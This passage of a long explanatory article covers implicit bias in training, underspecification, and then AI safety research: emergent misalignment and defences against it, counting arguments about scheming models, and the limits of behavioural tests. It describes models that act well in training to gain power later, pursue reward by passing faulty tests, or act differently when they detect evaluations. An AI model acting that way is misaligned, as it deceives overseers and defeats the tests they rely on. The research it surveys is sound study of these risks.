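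They also varied the mix of training examples. People who want to detect malicious code will usually have mostly harmless examples, but CCS was designed for data with equal numbers of each. Another test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident only about the mathematics. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges.

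Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained several unsupervised predictors and combined them, hoping that at least one had learned to predict truth. They also used labelled easy questions to exclude irrelevant concepts. Both remedies helped sometimes, but not reliably.

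## Which of the equally good solutions does training find?

A probe trained to find truth may find political leaning instead, because both can satisfy its objective. A problem with only two weights can show how the starting weights and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) determine which solution training finds.

### One example, three answers

Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the output 5, and the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, so the solution set is a line.

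Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. With this example, that direction is always (1, 2) or its opposite. Starting from (0, 0), the weights therefore move straight to (1, 2), which fits because 1 + 4 = 5. Starting from (5, 0), they never move, because the error is already zero. Starting from (3, 0), they end at (3.4, 0.8).

The direction (1, 2) is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so gradient descent always ends at the solution closest to its starting point. When it starts from zero, this is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though the loss has no term for distance from the starting point or the size of the weights.

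Now write each weight as a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and train the u's and v's instead. The model can still represent exactly the same functions, and the loss is the same. Start all four numbers at a value α, so that both weights start at zero. The derivative of u² is 2u, so each number changes at a rate proportional to its own size and to its input. The u's therefore grow exponentially and the v's shrink exponentially, and both happen twice as fast for the second input. If the steps are very small, the weights at any time are

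w₁ = α²(eˢ − e⁻ˢ) and w₂ = α²(e²ˢ − e⁻²ˢ),

where s starts at zero and increases until the weights fit the example. If α is large, s stays close to zero and w₂ is about twice w₁, as in ordinary gradient descent. If α is tiny, s has to become large, and by then w₂ is far ahead of w₁:

| Starting value α | Final weights | Prediction for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | −0.19 |
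| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | −2.11 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | −2.46 |

As α shrinks, the weights approach (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Its sum is 2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2). Only the second weight is nonzero in this solution because each unit of it adds 2 to the prediction, while each unit of the first adds only 1.

The three solutions (1, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) agree on the training example, but for the input (2, −1) they predict 0, 10 and −2.5. The data support all three predictions equally. A tiny α is a good choice if the true output depends on only one of the two inputs, but a large α may be better if it depends on both.

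Researchers call this kind of preference an *implicit bias*, the part of a method's inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm rather than from an explicit term in the objective. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a widespread belief that implicit bias is a key reason large neural networks work well on new data. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analysed models like the one with squares and showed how the scale of the starting weights controls the change from one bias to the other.

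*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reports that making such a model k times as wide has the same effect as multiplying the starting scale by √k. In classification, the length of training also matters. The usual loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep moving after every example is classified correctly. With enough training, a model that starts with large weights reaches the same bias as one that starts with tiny weights.

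### Two accounts for deep networks

Deep networks have far too many weights for such a calculation, and researchers disagree about why training usually finds functions that work on new data. One account extends the example above and attributes the choice to the path that gradient descent takes, with exact results for simple models. For instance, if a straight line can separate two classes of points, gradient descent with the usual loss approaches the line farthest from the nearest points. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) lists similar results in which gradient methods favour small weights, low-rank weight matrices, or solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

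On the other account, the path matters less than how much of the weight space each function occupies. Suppose a network has 100 weights, each either 1 or −1. One function that fits the data requires particular values for 20 of the weights and works with any values for the other 80, so 2⁸⁰ settings produce it. A more complicated function that also fits requires particular values for 60 weights, so only 2⁴⁰ settings produce it. Someone who drew settings at random and kept the first one that fitted would get the simpler function about a trillion times as often as the other. If gradient descent behaves roughly like random drawing, it will usually find the simpler function too.

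This account depends on weight ambiguity, so it cannot explain the example with two plain weights, where each function has exactly one setting. Deep networks, however, have plenty of weight ambiguity. The account also gives a reason for the preference for simple mappings that Galanti and colleagues proposed in their work on unpaired translation.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two ways of choosing a function. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even digits from odd ones. They then recorded how it labelled 100 test images, and treated each possible set of 100 labels as a different function. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of these, or about 10³⁰, and the network can produce any of them while labelling every training image correctly.

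They trained the network a million times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the best direction from a few examples at each step. Repeatedly sampling random weights until the network fitted 10,000 images was not feasible, so they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The average test error was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for random sampling. The two methods also agreed well for other optimisers, kinds of network and data, including film reviews.

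The agreement is less surprising than it might seem with 10³⁰ possible functions. Only 166,751 of them make three errors or fewer on the 100 images, so any two accurate methods will concentrate on a tiny fraction of the total. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is close to a product of 100 separate error rates. The agreement therefore largely means that both methods tend to misclassify the same images. This is still evidence that the architecture influences the outcome, but it does not show that the optimiser has no influence. Mingard and colleagues describe smaller differences that depend on the optimiser and its settings.

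### Training without gradients

A more direct test is to remove gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained networks with several methods that do not use gradients. The simplest, "guess and check", draws all the weights at random between −1 and 1 until the network classifies every training example correctly. This takes too long with more than a few examples, so they used between 2 and 32 images from two classes. Their network had over 10,000 weights, enough that it could classify all the training images correctly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong.

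The networks found by guessing were about as accurate on new images as those trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which is that among the weights that fit the training data, those that also work on new data occupy a much larger volume than those that don't.

But slides for a talk on the work show that Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights. Without this restriction, SGD would have done much better, because most networks found by guessing had a higher loss.

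Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem, again with the scale of the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is low and the gradients are tiny as soon as the network classifies every example correctly. Training then nearly stops, even though some examples are still very close to the boundary between the classes.

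Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks for each method. With the large starting weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guessing. With starting weights on a standard scale, SGD reached 96.3%. Changing the scale did not affect guessing, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change how these networks classify images.

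They also started SGD from networks found by guessing. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. So for these small data sets, the path training takes affects the test accuracy of the solution it finds.

Making the network wider improved SGD but not guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute that benefit to the optimiser. Making it deeper made guessing less accurate and did not help SGD. They attribute this to the architecture, but don't conclude that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

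### Does the optimiser matter less with more data?

Real training sets have far more than 32 examples, too many for guessing to find a network that fits them. Other methods can estimate how many networks have a given accuracy without guessing. Yang and colleagues used one such method on larger data sets and reported in 2026 that typical networks with a low training loss often did at least as well on new data as carefully trained ones.

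Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile this with the results of Peleg and Hein by studying data sets of intermediate size. They used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, among networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and tends to accept changes that lead to combinations it has visited less often. Keeping the visits even requires an estimate of how many networks have each combination. Some runs took more than three weeks.

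The table shows their results for the smallest of three networks, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all networks that classify every training image correctly. The last column is the random networks' error rate divided by the trained networks' error rate.

| Training images | Random (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Difference | Ratio of errors |
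|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Gradient descent had a smaller advantage with 600 images than with 30 in all three networks and on both data sets. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

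The error ratios complicate this conclusion. A difference in accuracy has to shrink as both methods approach 100%. Gradient descent's relative advantage also shrank on the clothes, but on the digits it grew from 1.7 times fewer errors to 2.2 times fewer. The other two networks show the same contrast between the data sets. Pakman and colleagues also acknowledge that networks with ordinary weights might behave differently.

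Madhow and Wang have since proved that random sampling can work for ordinary weights. They assume that a small network, with width w and depth d, can produce the correct outputs to within a small error. They then choose at random among all the weights with which a larger network, of width W and depth D, fits n training examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the chosen network is noticeably wrong is at most about

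wdWD / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Suppose the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10, so it has about 10 million weights, and a network of width 10 and depth 3 would be enough. Then wdWD is 300,000, so the number of examples needed can be much smaller than the number of weights. The proof works because the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways.

The theorem shows that a good optimiser isn't always necessary, but it doesn't show that real optimisers behave like random sampling. It applies only if a small network can compute the intended function. If the intended function needs a large network and a small one fits the training data equally well, the same argument implies that random sampling is more likely to find the wrong function.

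*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses the volume hypothesis to explain why training on part of a large data set doesn't find the better functions learned from the whole set, even though those functions also fit the part. It proposes that other functions occupy more of the weight space when there are fewer examples to fit. More data would then help by excluding functions that would otherwise take up most of the space.

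### When the seed decides

These experiments test networks on new examples of the same kind as the training data. On other kinds of input, networks that differ only in their random seed can behave very differently.

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on examples that swapped the subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which it does not.

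The training data contained few pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings. A model could therefore do well either by checking whether all the words of the second sentence appear in the first or by learning who did what to whom. This is an off-data ambiguity, and changing the random seed was enough to change which strategy a model learned.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues named the problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data but differ in ways that matter once people use them. They found examples in image recognition, language, medicine and genetics. In one, they trained networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The networks did about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied more on images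 from a type of camera missing from the training data.

BERT is small by current standards, so these results don't show how much the seed matters for today's models. Newer experiments suggest that some outcomes are more stable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied language models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. They varied the learning schedule for one such training set, looking for a solution that fitted the examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no convincing case. This is weaker evidence than a test with 100 seeds would give, and it doesn't prove that no such solution exists. Changes to the training data, however, have produced other solutions.

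### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, *emergent misalignment*, in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary programming requests with code with hidden security flaws. The models learned to do this, but some also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting self-harm or expressing racist views. The effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o.

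The training examples also leave open how the model behaves outside the training data. It could learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or it could learn to be harmful in general.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested ways to get the narrow result instead of the broad one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one of four areas. Another language model then judged its answers both to general questions and to new questions from the same area. They compared several changes to the training:

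- *A penalty on changed outputs.* This adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's predictions and the original model's, measured on the harmful training examples.
- *A penalty on changed activations.* This is similar, but compares internal activations.
- *Persona vectors.* During training, the researchers add a direction associated with "evil" answers to the model's activations. The weights then have less need to change in that direction, and the researchers remove the addition after training.
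- *An inoculation prompt.* The training prompts tell the model that it is an evil assistant, and the test prompts don't.
- *Mixed-in data.* The researchers add harmless examples, equal to 5% of the training set, either at random or by a selection rule.

The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful but still coherent, for two of the four areas:

| Training | Medical: general questions | Medical: same area | Legal: general questions | Legal: same area |
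|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Harmful examples only | 19.8 | 51.7 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| Penalty on outputs | 1.6 | 35.8 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| Penalty on activations | 20.2 | 51.3 | 26.8 | 22.0 |
| Persona vectors | 0.2 | 29.7 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8 | 52.5 | 16.5 | 18.1 |
| Random harmless examples | 4.4 | 52.0 | 2.3 | 21.2 |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.5 | 52.4 | 0.8 | 21.7 |

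In the last row, the model gave as many harmful answers in the trained area as it did without any defence, but very few elsewhere. So a narrow solution exists and training can reach it, although training on the harmful examples alone usually does not.

So few examples are enough because of how they were selected. Kaczér and colleagues compared each harmless answer's loss under an ordinary model with its average loss under models they had already made broadly harmful in other areas. They chose the answers for which the harmful models' loss was higher by the largest proportion, and left out refusals because including them made the model's other answers less coherent. The narrow and broad solutions have about the same loss on the original training set, but the broad solution has a higher loss when the selected examples are added.

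The penalty on outputs, by contrast, applies to the harmful examples themselves, so it also discourages the behaviour they teach. This is why harmful answers fell in the trained area too. That effect is desirable when the examples teach harmful medical advice, but the penalty could also stop a model from learning a useful skill. Kaczér and colleagues tested this by training the model on arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped. On the first level of swaps, ordinary training raised its score from 0% to 30%, but with the penalty it stayed at 0%. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

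Persona vectors had a different side effect, which was to interfere with learning. Reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%, but accuracy fell to 38% when a strong persona vector was added during training. Mixing in harmless examples did not have this effect. Most of these scores, including those in the table, come from a single run, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

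### Why does the broad solution win?

Kaczér and colleagues describe an explanation by Soligo and colleagues that resembles the example with two weights. According to this explanation, becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the model's weights than becoming harmful in only one area, and the result is also more stable. If fine-tuning tends to stop close to its starting point, as gradient descent does in the linear example, it will tend to find the generally harmful solution.

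In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment comes from overlap between the network's features. A language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If the direction for insecure code has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a direction for harmful advice, a training step that moves the activations one unit along the first also moves them 0.3 units along the second. Training on one feature therefore also strengthens harmful features whose directions overlap with it, even if no training example requires this.

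If a few directions cause the spread, blocking them should prevent it. *BLOCK-EM* identifies a small set of internal features that control the misbehaviour and penalises the model for strengthening them during training. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at its task. But the misbehaviour returned when training continued long enough, apparently through other features or layers. The penalty made the broad solution harder to reach but didn't remove it from the solution set. Soligo and colleagues found a similar weakness in the penalty on outputs. When they trained the model a little further without the penalty, the misbehaviour spread.

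Details of the data that seem unrelated to harm also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples reversed emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect turned out to depend on the length of the responses in that particular data set. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content the same, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

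According to the "piggyback" hypothesis, proposed in June 2026, the spread comes from tokens that different prompts share. Chat models usually receive every question inside the same fixed text, which may include a standard opening instruction and markers for whose turn it is. If all the harmful examples contain this text, a model can learn to give harmful answers whenever the text is present. The test questions contain it too, so the misbehaviour will look completely general. Without the shared text, the model might misbehave much less.

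The same kind of learning can make inoculation prompting look like a better defence than it is. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that a fixed prompt or a repeated phrase in training can lead a model to learn a behaviour only for prompts that contain it. An inoculation prompt is a fixed phrase included in the training prompts but not in the test prompts, so part of its benefit may come from this difference, whatever the phrase means. In that case the model would still have learned the misbehaviour, and similar wording in a user's prompt could trigger it.

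### When good behaviour stays narrow

Developers who train models to behave well want the training to affect situations it did not cover, so they usually have the opposite problem. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

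This is compatible with emergent misalignment because developers judge the two by different standards. In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, training only on harmful examples led to harmful answers to at most 26% of general questions. That rate is alarming in a product, but developers would call training on good behaviour a failure if it changed only 26% of a model's answers in new situations.

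The choice of examples matters here as well. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic worked with older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on similar situations improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas generalized better. It reduced misbehaviour in the test to almost zero, even though the model itself had to decide what to do in the test. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

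One possible reason is that a narrow rule, such as "don't do this in stories of this kind", fits training examples that resemble the test as well as a general rule does. If the examples are instead advice to other people about varied problems, few narrow rules would both fit them and improve the test score.

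## Can the solution be predicted in advance?

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by testing models they had already trained. Predicting such a result before training involves listing the solutions that fit the training data and ranking them by how likely training is to find each one.

Identifiability theory can produce the list of solutions if the objective is simple enough to analyse. For the examiners' marks, there are exactly two continuous conversions. For digits translated into digits, the solutions include permutations of the digits, but the theory could not have predicted which one CycleGAN would learn. Ranking the solutions by how likely a model is to learn them also requires a theory of inductive bias.

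Even the list of goals an AI system might learn is partly guesswork. *What goals will AIs have?* suggests unintended versions of the developers' instructions, high reward for its own sake, and proxies that correlated with reward in training, such as gaining knowledge or power. Nobody has derived these goals from a loss function, so there is no proof that the list is complete.

### The counting argument

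One way to predict which kind of solution training will find is to count the solutions of each kind. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of this argument: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that most goals that fit the training data are unintended, so training will probably find an unintended one.

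Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses a version about *schemers*, models that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. It has four steps:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. If the reward is for collecting gold coins, for example, the model has to value gold coins or something closely related.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training helps it gain power later, and power helps with almost any goal.
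3. Among the models that get high reward, there are therefore many more possible schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The second step applies only if the model understands its own training and can take it into account when planning, and if complying with that training would actually help the model reach its goal.

The fourth step is harder to defend, because it treats all possible models as about equally likely. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of the argument, which says that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

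### The objection from addition

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. A function drawn at random from these would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. The trained network, however, generalised to new problems.

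This prediction failed even though networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training set but less than 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Networks trained normally reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. Half of the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres if all side lengths are equally likely, but only an eighth do if all volumes are equally likely.

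They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The addition example doesn't support such a low figure, because removing an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They do mention some evidence against it, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But they only sketch this argument, and it doesn't give a probability either.

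### Counting programs instead of functions

Critics of the essay replied that we should count programs, or settings of a network's weights, instead of functions. Suppose every program is 20,000 bits long, and a general method for addition takes 1,000 bits. The other 19,000 bits can be anything, so 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ programs add correctly. If a program instead stores the 992 answers in a table, the table takes about 14,200 bits. That leaves at most 5,800 free bits, so at most 2⁵⁸⁰⁰ programs work this way, whatever they do with other inputs. A program drawn at random from the two groups combined would almost certainly add correctly.

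This is the same idea as the volume hypothesis, and it answers the objection from addition. But it makes the argument about goals much harder to complete, because someone now has to estimate how many settings of the weights produce each unintended goal, as well as show that there are many such goals. Nobody can make that estimate for a large language model, and it is slow to compute even for the small networks that Pakman and colleagues studied.

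A small experiment by Langosco and colleagues provides some evidence about which goals agents learn in training. They trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When they put the coin in random places in a few percent of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it, even though many stranger rules would also have fitted the new levels.

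The extra levels worked because going right was sometimes the wrong action in them. A capable schemer would choose the correct action in every training example, whatever its goal, so adding more examples, however varied, would not exclude it from the solution set. This doesn't show that training would find a schemer, and the game-playing agent was far too simple to scheme.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. A frog that snaps at small black dots catches the same flies as a frog that snaps at flies, if most of the dots are flies. In their view, there is no hidden fact about whether a frog is "really" aiming at dots or flies, and a goal is only a convenient summary of behaviour. But the two frogs still differ in behaviour, since only the first would snap at a black pellet, so the ambiguity remains even if we never mention goals.

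### Simplicity depends on the language

If simple solutions can be produced by more settings of the weights than complex ones, ranking goals by simplicity may be easier than counting those settings. Some researchers argue that this ranking favours schemers, because a schemer can have the simplest goal, while a well-behaved model needs a goal close to the one its developers specified, which may be complicated.

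The usual measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest description, which depends on the language used to write it. In the examiners example, 10x is shorter than 10 − 10x. But if we record the first examiner's marks as faults, v = 1 − x, the same two conversions become 10 − 10v and 10v, and the second is shorter.

Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other through an interpreter, so description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant. Theorists often ignore this constant, but Carlsmith is not sure that is safe here. If two goals differ by 50 bits and the interpreter takes 1,000, switching languages could change which goal is simpler. Defining the simplest solution as the most likely one would avoid the problem, but then simplicity could not explain why the solution is likely.

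Carlsmith often prefers to count the parameters a goal requires. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, so a schemer that lacked the concept of honesty would save about a millionth of the model's parameters at most.

The real saving would be much smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway to behave well in training. The goals differ only in how many parameters it takes to point to a concept the model already has. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to identify one. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal would save at most about 50 parameters.

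Carlsmith considers the schemer's simplicity advantage tiny, which is reasonable if simplicity matters because it leaves capacity free for other tasks. If simplicity matters instead because more parameter settings produce a simpler solution, each bit saved doubles the number of settings, and saving 50 bits would make a solution about a quadrillion times as likely. But a schemer may need extra parameters to work out when to behave well and when to stop. If this took 100 bits, the non-schemer would have the advantage. Simplicity therefore doesn't clearly favour either one.

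The simplicity argument also implies that if training strongly favoured simple goals and its path didn't matter, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins ends up with the goal of maximising hydrogen because that is the simplest goal available. Carlsmith doubts this would happen, partly because the path of training probably does matter.

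### From patterns in data to structure in models

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) hope to replace such arguments with a theory of how training data shape a model. They argue that patterns in the data determine the structures that form inside a network, which in turn determine how it behaves on new inputs. Developers who understood both steps could predict a model's behaviour from its data.

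The most precise part of their case comes from *singular learning theory*, which studies Bayesian learning in models where many different weights can produce the same function. Consider a region of weights around one solution. After n training examples, its probability is highest when the following quantity is lowest, leaving out smaller terms:

nL + λ log n.

Here L is the average loss of the solution. The learning coefficient λ measures its complexity and is lower when a larger volume of nearby weights works almost as well. The first term grows faster than the second as n increases, so the more accurate solution is eventually favored, but a simpler and less accurate one can be favored when n is small.

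Suppose the intended solution's loss is 0.01 lower than a simpler solution's, but its learning coefficient is 10 higher. The simpler solution is then more probable as long as 0.01n is less than 10 log n, where n is the number of training examples. This holds up to about 9,100 examples. So even if the objective identifies the intended function perfectly, a model trained on limited data may learn a different one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that human values are complicated enough for a model to learn a simple rule that mostly fits the data instead.

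In 2025, Carroll and colleagues tested singular learning theory by training small Transformers on a regression task. The networks first approached a simple solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. The estimated learning coefficient, which measures a solution's complexity, was lower for the first solution, as the theory predicts. This supports the theory's account of how training proceeds, although the theory describes Bayesian learning and the networks were trained by gradient descent. In this case, the preference for simplicity favoured the solution that generalised.

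The experiment also compared solutions the researchers already knew. To estimate a solution's λ, they need weights that produce it, so the formula can help them rank known candidates but not find new ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report no test of the theory on a model's values.

### Which motivations does training select?

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) start from what training rewards rather than the network's structure. They define a motivation as a tendency to choose actions that should lead to some outcome. They predict that training strengthens a motivation to the extent that the motivation leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it.

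Suppose developers reward a coding model for each test that its program passes, and one of the ten tests is wrong. A model that is motivated only to write correct code passes nine. Three other kinds of motivation can lead a model to pass all ten:

- *Fitness-seeking.* The model pursues reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as having influence once people use it.
- *Scheming.* The model pursues something that it can get only after training, such as long-term power.
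- *A patchwork of narrower motivations.* One might be to pass any test, and another to please the reward model. Together they produce the same behaviour.

The model therefore predicts that flawed rewards work against the motivations developers want. Similarly, CycleGAN's cycle term gave the intended translation a higher loss than one with a hidden signal.

The behavioural selection model doesn't rank the three alternatives, since all of them get the maximum score. To rank them, Mallen and Shlegeris use what they call implicit priors. Simplicity might favour fitness-seeking or scheming, because one general motivation covers every situation. Counting favours scheming, while a preference for fast computation favours the patchwork. Pretraining on human text might favour the intended motivations. Most of these are the same uncertain arguments as before, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't say how much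 weight each should get.

They also point out that training often doesn't reach the highest possible reward. A model that never exploits the faulty test will never be rewarded for it. If early penalties discourage one kind of cheating, the model may never discover a subtler version that would have worked. The behavioural selection model is not much help in predicting outcomes that depend on such accidents.

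The three alternatives lead to different predictions outside training. For example, developers could credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward should accept, while one that seeks influence after training should refuse, because accepting might stop the developers from releasing it. Mallen and Shlegeris report no experiments, but other researchers have since begun to measure reward-seeking in language models.

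A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (Mallen, 2026), adds that the model leaves out the effects of an AI system's reflection on its own motivations, which might turn out to be the main influence on them. It also leaves out ideas that AI systems pass to one another during deployment.

### What can behavioural tests settle?

Since nobody can yet rank solutions reliably, developers test models after training. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats such testing as an identifiability problem. A hypothesis about a model specifies how it would behave in every possible interaction, and a theorem describes when tests can't tell two hypotheses apart. It has three assumptions:

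1. The tests cover only a finite number of interactions.
2. A model's behaviour can depend on a signal that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, such as a particular prompt format.
3. Two hypotheses agree on every interaction in the tests but disagree on others.

Both hypotheses then give every possible test result the same probability, so no result can favour one over the other.

The third assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. The proof doesn't really need the second, because two models that ignore the signal but differ on some rare input would also pass the same tests. The second assumption matters more for what developers can do about the problem, since a model that can recognise tests may also recognise new ones.

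The theorem rules out certainty, but tests can still provide evidence. Suppose that out of 100 trained models, 90 are reliable, nine misbehave in ways that the tests detect, and one misbehaves only outside the tests. Before testing, 10% of the models are unreliable. Of the 91 that pass, one is unreliable, or about 1.1%. Repeating the same tests can't lower this figure. A theory of inductive bias would have to estimate how many models misbehave only outside the tests, because the tests can't reveal that number.

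Santos-Grueiro argues that inductive bias doesn't solve the problem, because a small language model easily learned to behave differently when its prompt announced an evaluation. But the training data contained examples of both behaviours, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would learn to switch without them.

### Tests that look like ordinary use

Different tests can expose a model that passed the original ones. In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, agents had to cross a grid without falling into lava. One agent was careful everywhere, while the other took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. During the original tests, a bridge always had guardrails, and the agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time, so the tests could not distinguish them. When the guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48.4% of the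 time.

Here it was enough to vary one cue, but developers may not know which cue matters. They can also try to make tests look exactly like ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can then differ between the two:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between tests and ordinary use in the probability of any set of actions. I is how many bits of information the model's observations give about whether it is in a test, if tests and ordinary use are equally likely. If I is zero, the model must behave the same way in both, on average. If I is 0.005 bits, the probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

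This would not be enough for rare disasters. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one in a thousand would require I < 0.0000005 bits. The observations also include the task itself, so the tests would have to contain the same mixture of situations as ordinary use. This is especially difficult if developers can't safely create the most concerning situation, such as a real opportunity to take control of a company's computers.

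### Looking inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's internal activations can avoid the theorem's conclusion if the two hypotheses predict different activations during the tests. Suppose one model always follows the same safety rule, while another first checks for signs of a test. Their answers could be identical in every test, but the researcher might find the check in the second model's activations. Mallen and Shlegeris add that a model may have little deliberate control over its activations, which would make them harder to fake than answers.

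But researchers also need to know what the activations mean. Two models can compute the same function with different internal representations, so their activations can differ even when their behaviour is the same on every input. The probes that Farquhar and colleagues tested sometimes detected a character's opinion instead of the truth. A probe for signs of a test could likewise detect something harmless, such as formal language. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can provide strong guarantees.

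### Reporting a range instead of one answer

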